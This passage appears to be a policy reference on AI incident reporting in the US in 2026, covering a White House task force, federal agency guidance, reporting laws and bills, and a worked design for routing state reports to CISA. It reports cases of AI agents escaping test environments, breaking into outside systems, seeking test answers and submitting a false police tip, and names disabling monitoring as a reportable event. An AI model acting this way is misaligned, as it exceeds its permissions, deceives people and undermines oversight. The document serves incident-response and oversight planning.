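One of the Force's jobs is to follow up a voluntary one-page accord of safety commitments that six AI companies signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but declined to join.

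Days later, President Trump named the Force's leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the federal personnel director. They answer to the president and his chief of staff. Stan reports that the Force has no budget or statutory authority.

The Force's first action was to tell AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and fix them. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces the demand to visa applications that an Anthropic model had submitted. Anthropic had itself reported them to the government, and the State Department said the model never compromised its systems. The Force's leaders nonetheless warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

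A demand for immediate disclosure can't help until the company knows that something has happened. Anthropic did not notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police for about two months, so immediate disclosure would have eliminated only the delay after Anthropic noticed it.

The Force can't fine a company that stays silent. In 2023 President Biden claimed stronger powers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president authority over industry, and required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the Commerce Department. That order didn't cover incidents, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

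Some of the Force's leaders do have legal powers in their other jobs. The FTC, which Ferguson heads, has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organisation METR over agents that escaped their tests. A company that reports candidly to the Force is therefore giving information to a body led in part by the head of an agency that may sue it. Hoefer points out that the details that help prevent the next incident, such as what engineers knew and when, are also valuable to plaintiffs and prosecutors.

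### The reporting process that Michael is designing

The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and put Michael in charge of building a reporting system for AI companies. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). These categories cover more than control incidents, because people cause jailbreaks and many hacks.

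The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules.

At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers, which would cover reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes a discussion of possible approaches, not an adopted rule. The task force also has a subcommittee on incident reporting and response, but it does not appear to have announced a working system by early December, so states have no published address or form to use.

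On 3 December the Force and the six companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. They also agreed to set up internal safety teams by 31 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Semafor report, adds that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" that the new internal controls should monitor.

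None of the four goals includes a duty to report incidents to the government. The auditors could still improve reporting, since they might notice incidents that a company's staff missed or played down.

### The guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA

The day after the Force's first meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the most detailed federal advice so far on AI incidents. It lists ten voluntary practices, including limiting what an agent can reach and checking that it is contained before restarting it. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public.

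The guidance defines a control incident much more broadly than the state laws define a critical safety incident. An incident can count even if the agent broke a rule that its operator only implied. It can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it doesn't have to involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent making unauthorised payments, contacting outsiders or operating physical equipment without permission.

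An event counts only if the agent's actions are "significant", but the guidance lists severity scores as future work. For now, it tells companies to write their own scoring criteria, so two developers could both follow it and report quite different events.

The agencies have already described "control incident" in two ways. Under the guidance, a control incident need not affect anyone outside the company. In its announcement four days later, NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer whose agent broke out of a test but stayed within the company's own network could easily read the announcement as excluding that incident.

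Hoefer says the guidance creates channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies. Near misses alone could give the agencies many reports to review. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have occurred in summer 2026. Without a shared severity scale, staff receiving those reports would have trouble deciding which to read first.

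What the agencies learn also depends on what the companies detect. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there was too much data for people to read. The guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone and asks companies to work with independent auditors, keep evidence, and give outsiders a way to report incidents to them.

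The guidance is addressed mainly to organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It is not addressed to state offices. A state could still use the federal definition when describing an incident to one of the agencies, which would at least give both a shared vocabulary.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments to learn from each other. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body about a qualifying event. States' notifications to the CDC are voluntary but resemble incident reporting, because the states and the CDC both know which cases qualify and where to send them.

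### CAISSI and the White House

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which wrote the guidance on NIST's behalf, is the most obvious federal recipient for a technical report. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and had its present name by October 2026, in line with the president's order on terminology.

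The centre's role in AI incidents comes from the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which aimed to build "mature federal capacity" for responding to them. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan's instruction that NIST, including the centre, work with industry to add AI to response standards and frameworks. This instruction gives the centre the job of writing standards for other people's responses, but no investigators to send out and no power to order a company to stop an agent.

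More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject in May. NIST's summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), came out on 2 November and still listed incident information sharing as future work, along with clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. That list doesn't mention state governments.

Reports sent to the centre may also reach the White House. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November based on unnamed sources, reports that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that this had raised concerns about the centre's independence. If the story is right, a state's report could reach senior officials quickly, which would be useful in an emergency. But under an informal arrangement, the state couldn't know who had read its report or whether politics had affected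 the centre's technical judgement. After the dispute over measles deaths in Pennsylvania, states have reason to ask for written terms.

### CISA and its unfinished reporting rule

CISA has more experience than the other agencies receiving incident reports and helping victims. Most of its reports are voluntary, but the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will make some compulsory. Companies in critical infrastructure, such as energy and banking, will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA will be able to subpoena a company it believes has failed to report.

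These duties can't begin until CISA finishes a detailed rule. CISA missed the statutory deadline, and in July SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that the agency hoped to finish by the autumn. The rule was still waiting for White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Meanwhile, CISA had added questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, to its existing form.

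The rule would help with only some AI incidents because it concerns cyber incidents that a company suffers. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, the victim would have the clearest duty to report, if it counted as critical infrastructure. The agents also took control of an internal OpenAI system, so the developer might have something to report too. The rule would probably not cover an agent that made unauthorised payments without compromising a computer.

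A law passed in January 2021 also requires CISA to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator in each state, whose duties include helping to share information about cyber threats. California's coordinator could tell Cal OES whom to call, somewhat as the CDC employees working in Michigan connected that state to the CDC. But Congress created the job to deal with ordinary cyber threats, and nothing requires a coordinator to pass on a report about an AI agent.

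### Does the law protect a company that reports?

Companies have some legal protection when they tell the government about a cyberattack. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies and state governments share "cyber threat indicators" with federal agencies and each other. An indicator is information needed to identify a threat, such as the flaw an intruder exploited or the address of the computer the intruder used.

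The Act shields private companies from lawsuits for sharing indicators if they follow its rules. Federal agencies can't release shared indicators under the Freedom of Information Act or use them to regulate the lawful activities of whoever shared them. State governments don't get this shield from lawsuits, but a state office can share indicators under the Act, and its state's public records law can't force it to release indicators it has received.

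An AI control incident fits the Act only in part. The Act defines a threat by what happens to a computer system and doesn't require a human attacker, so the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited at Hugging Face would probably qualify. A useful incident report would also include which safeguards the developer had turned off, what its staff knew in June, and why the agents went looking for test answers. Much of that would probably not count as indicators. The visa applications fit even less well, because the model used a public form and apparently didn't break into anything.

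The Act also protects only the sharing. It doesn't prevent lawsuits over the incident itself, so it would not have blocked California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Even this limited protection may soon end. In September Congress set the Act to lapse on 11 December 2026. If it lapses, new reports would not be protected, though information that companies had already shared would be. The Act also lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it.

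Three dozen business groups have asked for a ten-year renewal of the Act (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). On 7 December, four days before the Act was due to lapse, the White House told regulators to encourage companies to voluntarily share more information about threats (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Regulators can make reporting easier, but they can't replace the Act's immunity once Congress lets it expire.

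At the November meeting, the Force also considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The discussion concerned the victims of AI-powered attacks, and EconoTimes reports no new legal protection for them or for developers. The administration could promise not to use a report in some federal cases, but it could not make that promise on behalf of private plaintiffs or a state attorney general, so a safe harbour that covered their lawsuits too would need legislation.

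### What each body could do with a state's report

California's law lets officials send incident reports to the federal government, and no federal law generally forbids these bodies from accepting them. They differ in what they could do next:

| Body | May it receive a state's report? | Can it keep the report confidential? | Can it compel more information? | Can it act? | Does a rule connect it to the states? |
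|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Yes, but it has no published procedure | Probably, but no rule limits what it does with the report | No | Only through its leaders' own agencies | No |
| NIST, including CAISSI | Yes | Partly, for example to protect trade secrets | No | It can test models and advise | None for AI incidents |
| NSA | Yes | Yes, especially if it classifies the information | It has no general power over AI developers | It can analyse threats, issue warnings and protect national security systems | None for AI incidents |
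| CISA | Yes | Yes for cyber threat indicators, while the 2015 Act lasts | Only in narrow cases until the CIRCIA rule takes effect | It can warn victims and help those that ask | Yes, through the state coordinators, but only for cyber threats |
| FTC | Yes | Usually, if it belongs to an investigation | Yes, in an investigation | It can sue over unfair or deceptive practices | Yes, it can share files with state law enforcement |

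The Freedom of Information Act may not apply to the Force, because it covers federal agencies but not White House bodies that only advise and assist the president. A copy of a record that Clayton or Michael kept at his own agency could still be open to a request, subject to the usual exemptions.

Secrecy can also hinder a response. If the NSA learned from a state's report that an AI agent was using an unknown software flaw, it might classify its findings. Few state officials have security clearances, so the state that supplied the report might not be allowed to see the findings.

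Of the five bodies in the table, the FTC has the strongest legal powers, but it's a poor place to send an urgent warning. It can demand documents and ask a court to stop a practice, but both take time. Companies would also be less willing to report to a state that passed everything to the FTC. CISA is a better choice while an agent is still inside someone's computers, since it can warn the victim and offer help. If the break-in may be a crime, the FBI can investigate and seek a warrant. None of the five can simply order a developer to shut an agent down.

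### What Congress might change

Two House proposals from June 2026 would replace some of the voluntary arrangements with legal duties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft is aimed mainly at developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and would require them to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that broke the safety requirements could owe up to $1 million a day, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

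The draft would also extend the 2015 information-sharing Act until 2035. Congress has struggled to agree on a long renewal, partly because some members object to CISA.

The draft would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Laws about how people use or deploy models would stay in force. A document from Trahan's office says the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call notes that the bill doesn't distinguish this from preemption, in which a federal law displaces state ones. Incident reporting is hard to put in either category, because an agent can escape during training, testing or use by a customer.

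Trahan's office argues that the federal government can run these standards better. This argument has some merit for incident reports, since a single national recipient would not have to work out whether four state offices were describing the same event. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill would turn the current minimum in state law into a national maximum. The bill could also free smaller frontier developers from reporting incidents, which California requires of them regardless of revenue.

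If the state reporting duties disappeared, Cal OES and its counterparts would have few incident reports to forward. State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new standards, but they would need the federal government to tell them about incidents. This would reverse the disease notification model, in which states inform the federal government.

The second proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, deals with incidents more directly. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the secretary of commerce, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. PYMNTS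 describes no provision that would override state laws.

If the compromised internal system that OpenAI found on 5 July had counted as a security breach, the seven-day deadline would have made the report due on 12 July, the second day of the attack on Hugging Face. The Commerce Department might have been able to warn other companies if its staff had read the report at once and understood it. Moran's bill would require the department to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours, but those leaders could do little to stop an attack.

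Neither proposal would give the Commerce Department or CAISSI its own investigators to send when a state asks, as the CDC has. Johnson's article links to a report on another bill, which comes closer because it would create a federal body to investigate hacks driven by AI. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

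## Sending an AI incident report by the disease route: a worked design

No federal body has published a procedure for receiving AI incident reports from a state. The design below, modeled on disease notification, is original to this reference, and no government has adopted it. It relies on existing offices, mainly Cal OES, DIGIT and IEMA-OHS at the state level and CISA and CAISSI at the federal level.

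### A false tip as the test case

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form about unsolved murders on the Philadelphia police website. It claimed to recall seeing someone near the scene who matched a description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic was having the model make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms.

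The tip went to spam and never reached a homicide detective. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

No law required Anthropic to report the tip to a state. Pennsylvania has no AI incident law, and the event was far below California's threshold.

### A definition that the states vote on

The three states with AI incident laws would form a council modelled on the CSTE, with one vote each. Federal agencies and developers could comment on drafts. Other states could attend without a vote, because people affected by an incident may live there.

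The council's definition would separate the facts that trigger a report from the judgement about what they amount to. A developer would report any of these:

- An agent that the developer is training, testing or using internally enters, changes or sends false information to a computer system whose owner has not agreed to take part.
- An agent gets out of the environment its operator set for it, or disables or falsifies the monitoring.
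- A model gives someone substantial help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

The tip would meet the first test, which depends on the owner's consent, not the developer's instructions. That test excludes agents run by customers because they routinely fill in forms on other people's websites, and covering them would give the states more reports than they could handle.

The state would then classify the event, using the federal definition of a control incident where it could. NIST, NSA and CISA limit that definition to actions the AI was not instructed to take.

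A yearly vote would be too slow for AI, so the council would meet every three months. Any two states could make an emergency change, which would lapse after six months unless the full council confirmed it.

### Confirmed, probable and suspected incidents

| Class | What the state knows |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | Records show what happened, which model was involved and whether anyone directed it |
| Probable | Records show what happened, but the model or a person's part in it is still in doubt |
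| Suspected | Someone has made a credible report or a monitor has raised an alert, but nobody has checked the records |

The Philadelphia tip would be a probable incident. Nobody disputes what happened or which model did it, but Anthropic had told the model to carry out tasks on webpages and had not ruled out forms. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as an instruction.

Many suspected cases of Lyme disease stayed suspected because nobody had to follow them up. In this design, the state that received the report would have 14 days to reclassify a suspected incident or write down why it could not. It would also keep the underlying evidence so it could count old incidents again if the definition changed.

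The council would also need a counting rule. Anthropic's visa applications could count as one incident or 20. Events with the same model, test and cause would count as one incident, and the record would include the number of actions.

### Three deadlines

| Deadline for the state | When it applies | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | An agent is still active in someone else's systems, people may be in danger, or the event may involve a biological weapon | Phones the federal recipient before classifying the event, then sends a record the next working day |
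| 24 hours | The agent has stopped, but the people affected may not know, or other developers may have the same problem | Phones, then sends a record the same day |
| Monthly | A near miss, or an event that stayed inside the developer's own systems | Sends a record in the next batch |

The tip would fall under the 24-hour deadline because the police did not know that an AI model had written it.

These deadlines start when the state learns of the event. Because California usually gives developers 15 days to report, the state could meet its four-hour deadline and still report an event two weeks late. The council could ask developers to phone sooner, but requiring it would take a change in the law.

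### A record without trade secrets

A disease case notification needs only 12 fields to be valid, and an AI incident record could have the same number. This is how one might have looked for the tip on 1 October, if Anthropic had reported it to California:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident number | One number that every state and federal agency uses |
| Date of the event | 18 July 2026 |
| Date the developer found it | 28 September 2026 |
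| Type | Loss of control |
| Class | Probable |
| Developer and model | Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Setting | Testing |
| What happened | The model submitted a false witness statement through a public form |
| Who was affected | Philadelphia Police Department |
| Is the agent still active? | No, according to the developer |
| Do the people affected know? | Not yet |
| Whom to call | A named person at the company, with a number that works at night |

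The record leaves out model weights, code, training methods and details of any unpatched flaw. A responder that needs them can phone the company.

Each record would carry a label showing who may see it. Federal agencies already use a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol. The October guidance has the label that allows unrestricted sharing, but incident records would normally need a stricter one.

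CISA's existing form would need changes before states could use it. According to Mascellino, the version released in November asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. None of these categories quite fits a model that fills in a public form with an invented story.

### An agreement signed before the incident

States also need to know where to send the record. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), Anthropic contacted the Philadelphia police on October 7 and the State Department on October 8, and by October 9 it had also told the White House's Super Intelligence Force. A state office that had never handled such an event would have more trouble working out whom to contact.

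CISA would be the best single address for all three states, because it already takes incident reports and warns potential targets. It would pass each record to the right responder under a short agreement with these terms:

- Federal agencies may use the record to respond to the incident and prevent others like it. They need the state's consent to pass it to an enforcement agency, unless the law requires them to.
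- CISA warns the state before giving the record to a court or releasing it under the Freedom of Information Act, where the law allows a warning.
- If a federal agency and the state classify an incident differently, anything they publish gives both classifications.
- CISA tells the state within ten days what it did with the record.
- Everyone takes part in a practice call twice a year.
- Either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

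The CDC spent much of the 2022 mpox outbreak getting agreements signed, so the three states should sign theirs before they have anything to report. The design includes a ten-day reply because states keep notifying the CDC partly for the help they get in return. If Cal OES sent records for a year and heard nothing back, its staff would reasonably stop making the effort.

### A different responder for each kind of event

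The national plan for cyber incidents already divides up the response. A draft update describes four lines of effort (CISA, 2024): asset response, which helps the victim; threat response, which pursues whoever is responsible; intelligence support; and the affected organisation's own response. The plan fits an AI-powered cyberattack well but is less suited to an agent that goes wrong without an attacker.

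| Event | Who responds first | Who else helps | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CISA warns and helps the victim | The FBI investigates, and the NSA analyses the threat | A way to find out quickly whose agent it is |
| Biological | The state health department calls the CDC | The FBI investigates, and CAISSI tests the model | A rule for when help from a model is serious enough to call |
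| Loss of control | The developer stops the agent, and CISA warns anyone affected | CAISSI advises on the model | Federal investigators, and power to order a shutdown |

An event can belong to two rows. The Hugging Face breach was both a cyber event and a loss of control, so CISA and CAISSI would each have had work to do.

The biological route requires the fewest new arrangements. A health department already phones the CDC within four hours if it suspects that someone has deliberately released plague. A state AI office could call its state's health department, which would then phone the CDC in the same way. Each FBI field office also has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction.

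CISA's cybersecurity coordinator in Pennsylvania could have called the police about the tip. Cal OES might not have been able to, because California's law doesn't mention sharing reports with police in another state. New York's law gives broader permission, which would cover sharing with them.

### What could start now

| Piece | Possible now by agreement | Needs state law | Needs Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
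| Definition | States use it to decide what to notify | Developers have to report everything it covers | The same duty applies in every state |
| Three classes | All of it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Deadlines | States phone within 4 or 24 hours | Developers have less time to tell the state | Developers have one national deadline |
| Record | States send the facts they have | Developers have to fill in every field | Nothing |
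| Standing agreement | Limits on use, sharing and publication | Protection from state penalties for prompt reports | Protection from private lawsuits in every state, and new exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act |
| Responders | A contact list and practice calls | Power to shut down a model within the state's reach | National investigators and a national shutdown power |

New York might be able to broaden its reporting duty by regulation. In California, developers could volunteer reports of less serious events, but their lawyers might advise against it. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests, and it isn't clear that voluntary reports would get the same protection.

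The agreements alone would therefore give three states a way to send reports to CISA, but they would have very few to send. Developers have to report only events that meet the existing definition, and most of the known incidents of 2026 don't.

### How much sooner would the police have known?

Hoefer observes that the Philadelphia episode involves at least three different clocks. The police heard 81 days after the event, and most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip:

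| Stage | Dates | Days | Under the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | 18 July to 28 September | 72 | 72 |
| Detection to telling the police | 28 September to 7 October | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 18 July to 7 October | 81 | 76 |

The last column shows what would have happened if California had adopted the broader definition and the 72-hour deadline used in New York and Illinois. Anthropic would have reported to Cal OES by 1 October, and the state would have phoned CISA by 2 October. If CISA had called Philadelphia that day, the police would have known five days sooner. California's current 15-day deadline would have expired on 13 October, after Anthropic actually told the police.

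The design would have saved only five days, and without a change in California's law it would have saved none unless Anthropic had volunteered a report. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, but a reporting deadline could not have made Anthropic detect the tip sooner.

To find Cyclospora cases sooner, the CDC told doctors to order a specific test for it. A federal recipient of AI incident reports could similarly describe each new kind of incident to every frontier developer and ask them to search their own records for it.

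At present developers learn what to look for from the news. In July, Anthropic began checking its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Whyte, who teaches homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University, told VCU News that "the detection system was a competitor's press release". Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 evaluations and found that models had got into the live systems of three organisations, none of which had noticed. The company says a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left internet access available during the tests.

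That review began within two weeks of the false tip, but Anthropic didn't find the tip for another two months. The tip came from ordinary web tasks, not a cybersecurity test. If a federal agency had asked developers in late July to look for any unwanted contact with outside systems, Anthropic might have found it weeks earlier, though nobody can say how many. A company could have refused the request, but this part of the design needs no new law and addresses the longer delay.

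### Why not report straight to Washington?

Disease reports pass through the states because millions of patients see local doctors, and local nurses have to follow up. AI has a handful of frontier developers, and all of them can contact CISA themselves. Sending a report to Sacramento first adds a step, and possibly a day, without the local follow-up that justifies the step for disease. Driverless-car companies already report crashes directly to a federal regulator.

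Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal for a national database from the Future Society, a nonprofit. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They could also choose to report near misses and operational failures. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned that a sweeping requirement could burden companies and produce little useful information.

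CIRCIA, the 2022 cyber incident law, is the nearest existing model for reporting directly to the federal government, and it has been slow to take effect. It still had no final rule in November 2026. CISA proposed one in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. At the same pace, an AI law passed in early 2027 would not require any reports until late 2031 at the earliest.

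Many commenters wanted CISA to narrow the rule and align it with other federal reporting requirements. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into aligning it, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). SC Media also attributes some of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. An AI law need not take as long, because Congress could let an agency issue orders to named companies, as NHTSA does for driverless cars.

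CIRCIA would not have caught the tip even if it had been in force, because nobody had broken into a police computer.

Direct reporting to CISA is faster than routing reports through a state, so the design should allow it. A developer could send the same record to the state and to CISA at the same time. The state would still classify the incident, keep its own copy and ask why if no response followed. That second copy is the best reason to keep the states involved, and it would be useful whether a state or Congress imposed the duty to report.

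### The company at fault writes the report

A laboratory that reports a positive test has done nothing wrong, whereas an AI developer is often reporting its own mistake. In a food poisoning outbreak, the restaurant chain is in the developer's position, and health officials hear from patients and laboratories rather than relying on restaurants to report themselves.

Developers don't always disclose everything officials ask for. Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic in August about the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs he asked for or fully answered most of his questions. One unanswered question was how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers. A congressman's letter has no legal force, but current state laws wouldn't have produced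 that number either.

Fear of lawsuits is part of the problem. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society told Bloomberg Government that reporting should reduce a company's legal risk, because the company could show in court that it had taken part in safety monitoring and made improvements. That may be true for a company that reported promptly and fixed the fault, but it would do little to reassure one whose report showed that engineers had seen a warning and carried on.

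The best answer is to collect information from the public as well, including victims. Cal OES already accepts public reports, and the council could classify an incident as suspected on a victim's report alone. But the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not noticed the intrusions, and the Philadelphia police had put the tip in spam. Victims could report AI agents reliably only if the agents identified themselves to the websites they use.

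Outside investigators can do more. Anthropic signed an agreement, initially for eight weeks, that gave the research organisation METR wide access to transcripts, including ones from outside the period of the incidents, and let employees share confidential information. METR's access at OpenAI had covered only about two and a half weeks of activity. But both companies chose their own terms, and a company with more to hide could refuse. The design has no remedy for a developer determined to conceal an incident unless a law lets someone inspect the logs.

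### Can anyone learn from a few rare events?

National disease figures are useful largely because there are so many cases. Three states might receive only a few reports of serious AI incidents a year, and random variation would swamp most changes. Suppose the true rate stayed at three a year and the incidents were independent. The chance of five or more in any one year would be

1 − e⁻³ (1 + 3 + 3²/2 + 3³/6 + 3⁴/24) ≈ 0.18

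Nearly one year in five would therefore look like a sharp increase even though nothing had changed.

Health departments call the CDC about botulism because one case can mean that contaminated food is still on sale, rather than to plot a trend. A single report of an escaped agent is similarly useful, because someone may need to warn the victim or ask other developers to check their systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes discovering new kinds of risk among the uses of incident reports, and one event can be enough to reveal one.

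There would be more near misses, and they might eventually support statistics if developers also reported how much they used their agents. Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, made this point to Bloomberg Government by comparing AI with aviation, where the government knows how safe flying is per mile. Until the states have a comparable rate for AI agents, the council should publish descriptions of incidents and not infer a trend from the yearly totals.

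### Reports that help attackers

A collection of reports about how AI agents escape would interest criminals and foreign intelligence services. It would also interest competitors.

Leaving technical details out of the record removes much of the danger, because someone who stole all the records would learn that agents had escaped but not how. The details would stay with the company and the responder. Mascellino notes that a federal programme for critical infrastructure information can also protect voluntary reports to CISA from disclosure. The programme may not cover a report about an AI test, or one that a state had required and then forwarded.

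Secrecy also has risks. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, told Bloomberg Government that when organisations hide security problems, only the attackers know about them. His argument is convincing when criminals have already found the flaw, but weaker when only a model in a laboratory has found it. In that case, a responder should help fix the flaw before anyone publishes it.

### If a state distrusts the recipient

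After the dispute over Pennsylvania's measles deaths, a state might expect the federal government to play down an incident at a company it favours or exaggerate one at a company it dislikes. For example, California officials might hesitate to send the administration a report about an Anthropic model, because Anthropic has been in court with the Pentagon.

The design gives a distrustful state some protection. The state would keep its own copy of the record, publish its own classification and be able to leave the agreement. It could send the record to the other two states where their laws allowed it. It could also share less, because the first phone call needs only enough information to warn the victim.

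A federal agency could still break its promises. The agreement would set rules for how officials use a record, but a state would have trouble getting a court to enforce them and could not take back a record it had already sent. Pennsylvania seems to have kept notifying the CDC anyway, presumably because it still got something from the arrangement, but the AI version does not yet offer states a comparable benefit.

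### What an agreement can't supply

The federal government contributes a lawful recipient, money, data protection and the capacity to respond to disease notification. AI incident reporting has some of each:

| Federal contribution | In public health | For AI incidents | Can an agreement fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful recipient | The CDC, under section 301 of the Public Health Service Act | CISA, NIST and the NSA can accept reports, but nobody has told the states which to use | Yes |
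| Money | Grants pay for state staff and computer systems | No federal grant programme for state AI incident offices | Only in part |
| Data protection | Privacy and security laws cover patients' records | Some protection for cyber threat information and trade secrets | Only in part |
| Capacity to respond | The CDC sends investigators and runs laboratories, and the FDA can trace and stop food | CISA helps victims and CAISSI tests models | Only in part |

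Arranging a federal recipient is the easy part, because the three state laws already allow officials to send reports to federal agencies. A letter from CISA naming an office and a telephone number would mostly settle where to send them.

Funding matters less here than it does for disease surveillance, because three offices handling a few dozen reports a year would need only a handful of staff each, and New York and Illinois can charge large developers for the cost. CISA could share its forms and software for free. If the federal government wanted every state to have an AI incident office, Congress would have to pay for those offices.

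An agreement can limit what officials do with a record, but it can't override the Freedom of Information Act or stop a private plaintiff from suing. It also can't replace the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information if Congress lets that law lapse.

The largest gap is the capacity to respond, though an agreement could reduce it. The CDC had staff working inside Michigan's health department, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies lend employees to states. CAISSI could place a model specialist at Cal OES in the same way. Developers could agree in advance to answer a responder's questions and keep the relevant logs.

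All of this depends on the developer's cooperation. The Super Intelligence Force told companies in October that notification and remediation were "not optional", but Curi and colleagues found no explanation of what would happen to a company that ignored it. ABC News reports that President Trump has called the September accord between the companies and the White House "morally binding". In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, testimony to two House subcommittees, Leiserson (2026) called for congressional leadership to shore up the country's institutions against AI-enabled cyber risk.

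Taylor Farms withdrew its lettuce without an order. If it had refused, a 2011 food safety law would have let the FDA order a recall. No federal agency has a similar power over a developer that refuses to shut down an agent still inside another company's network.
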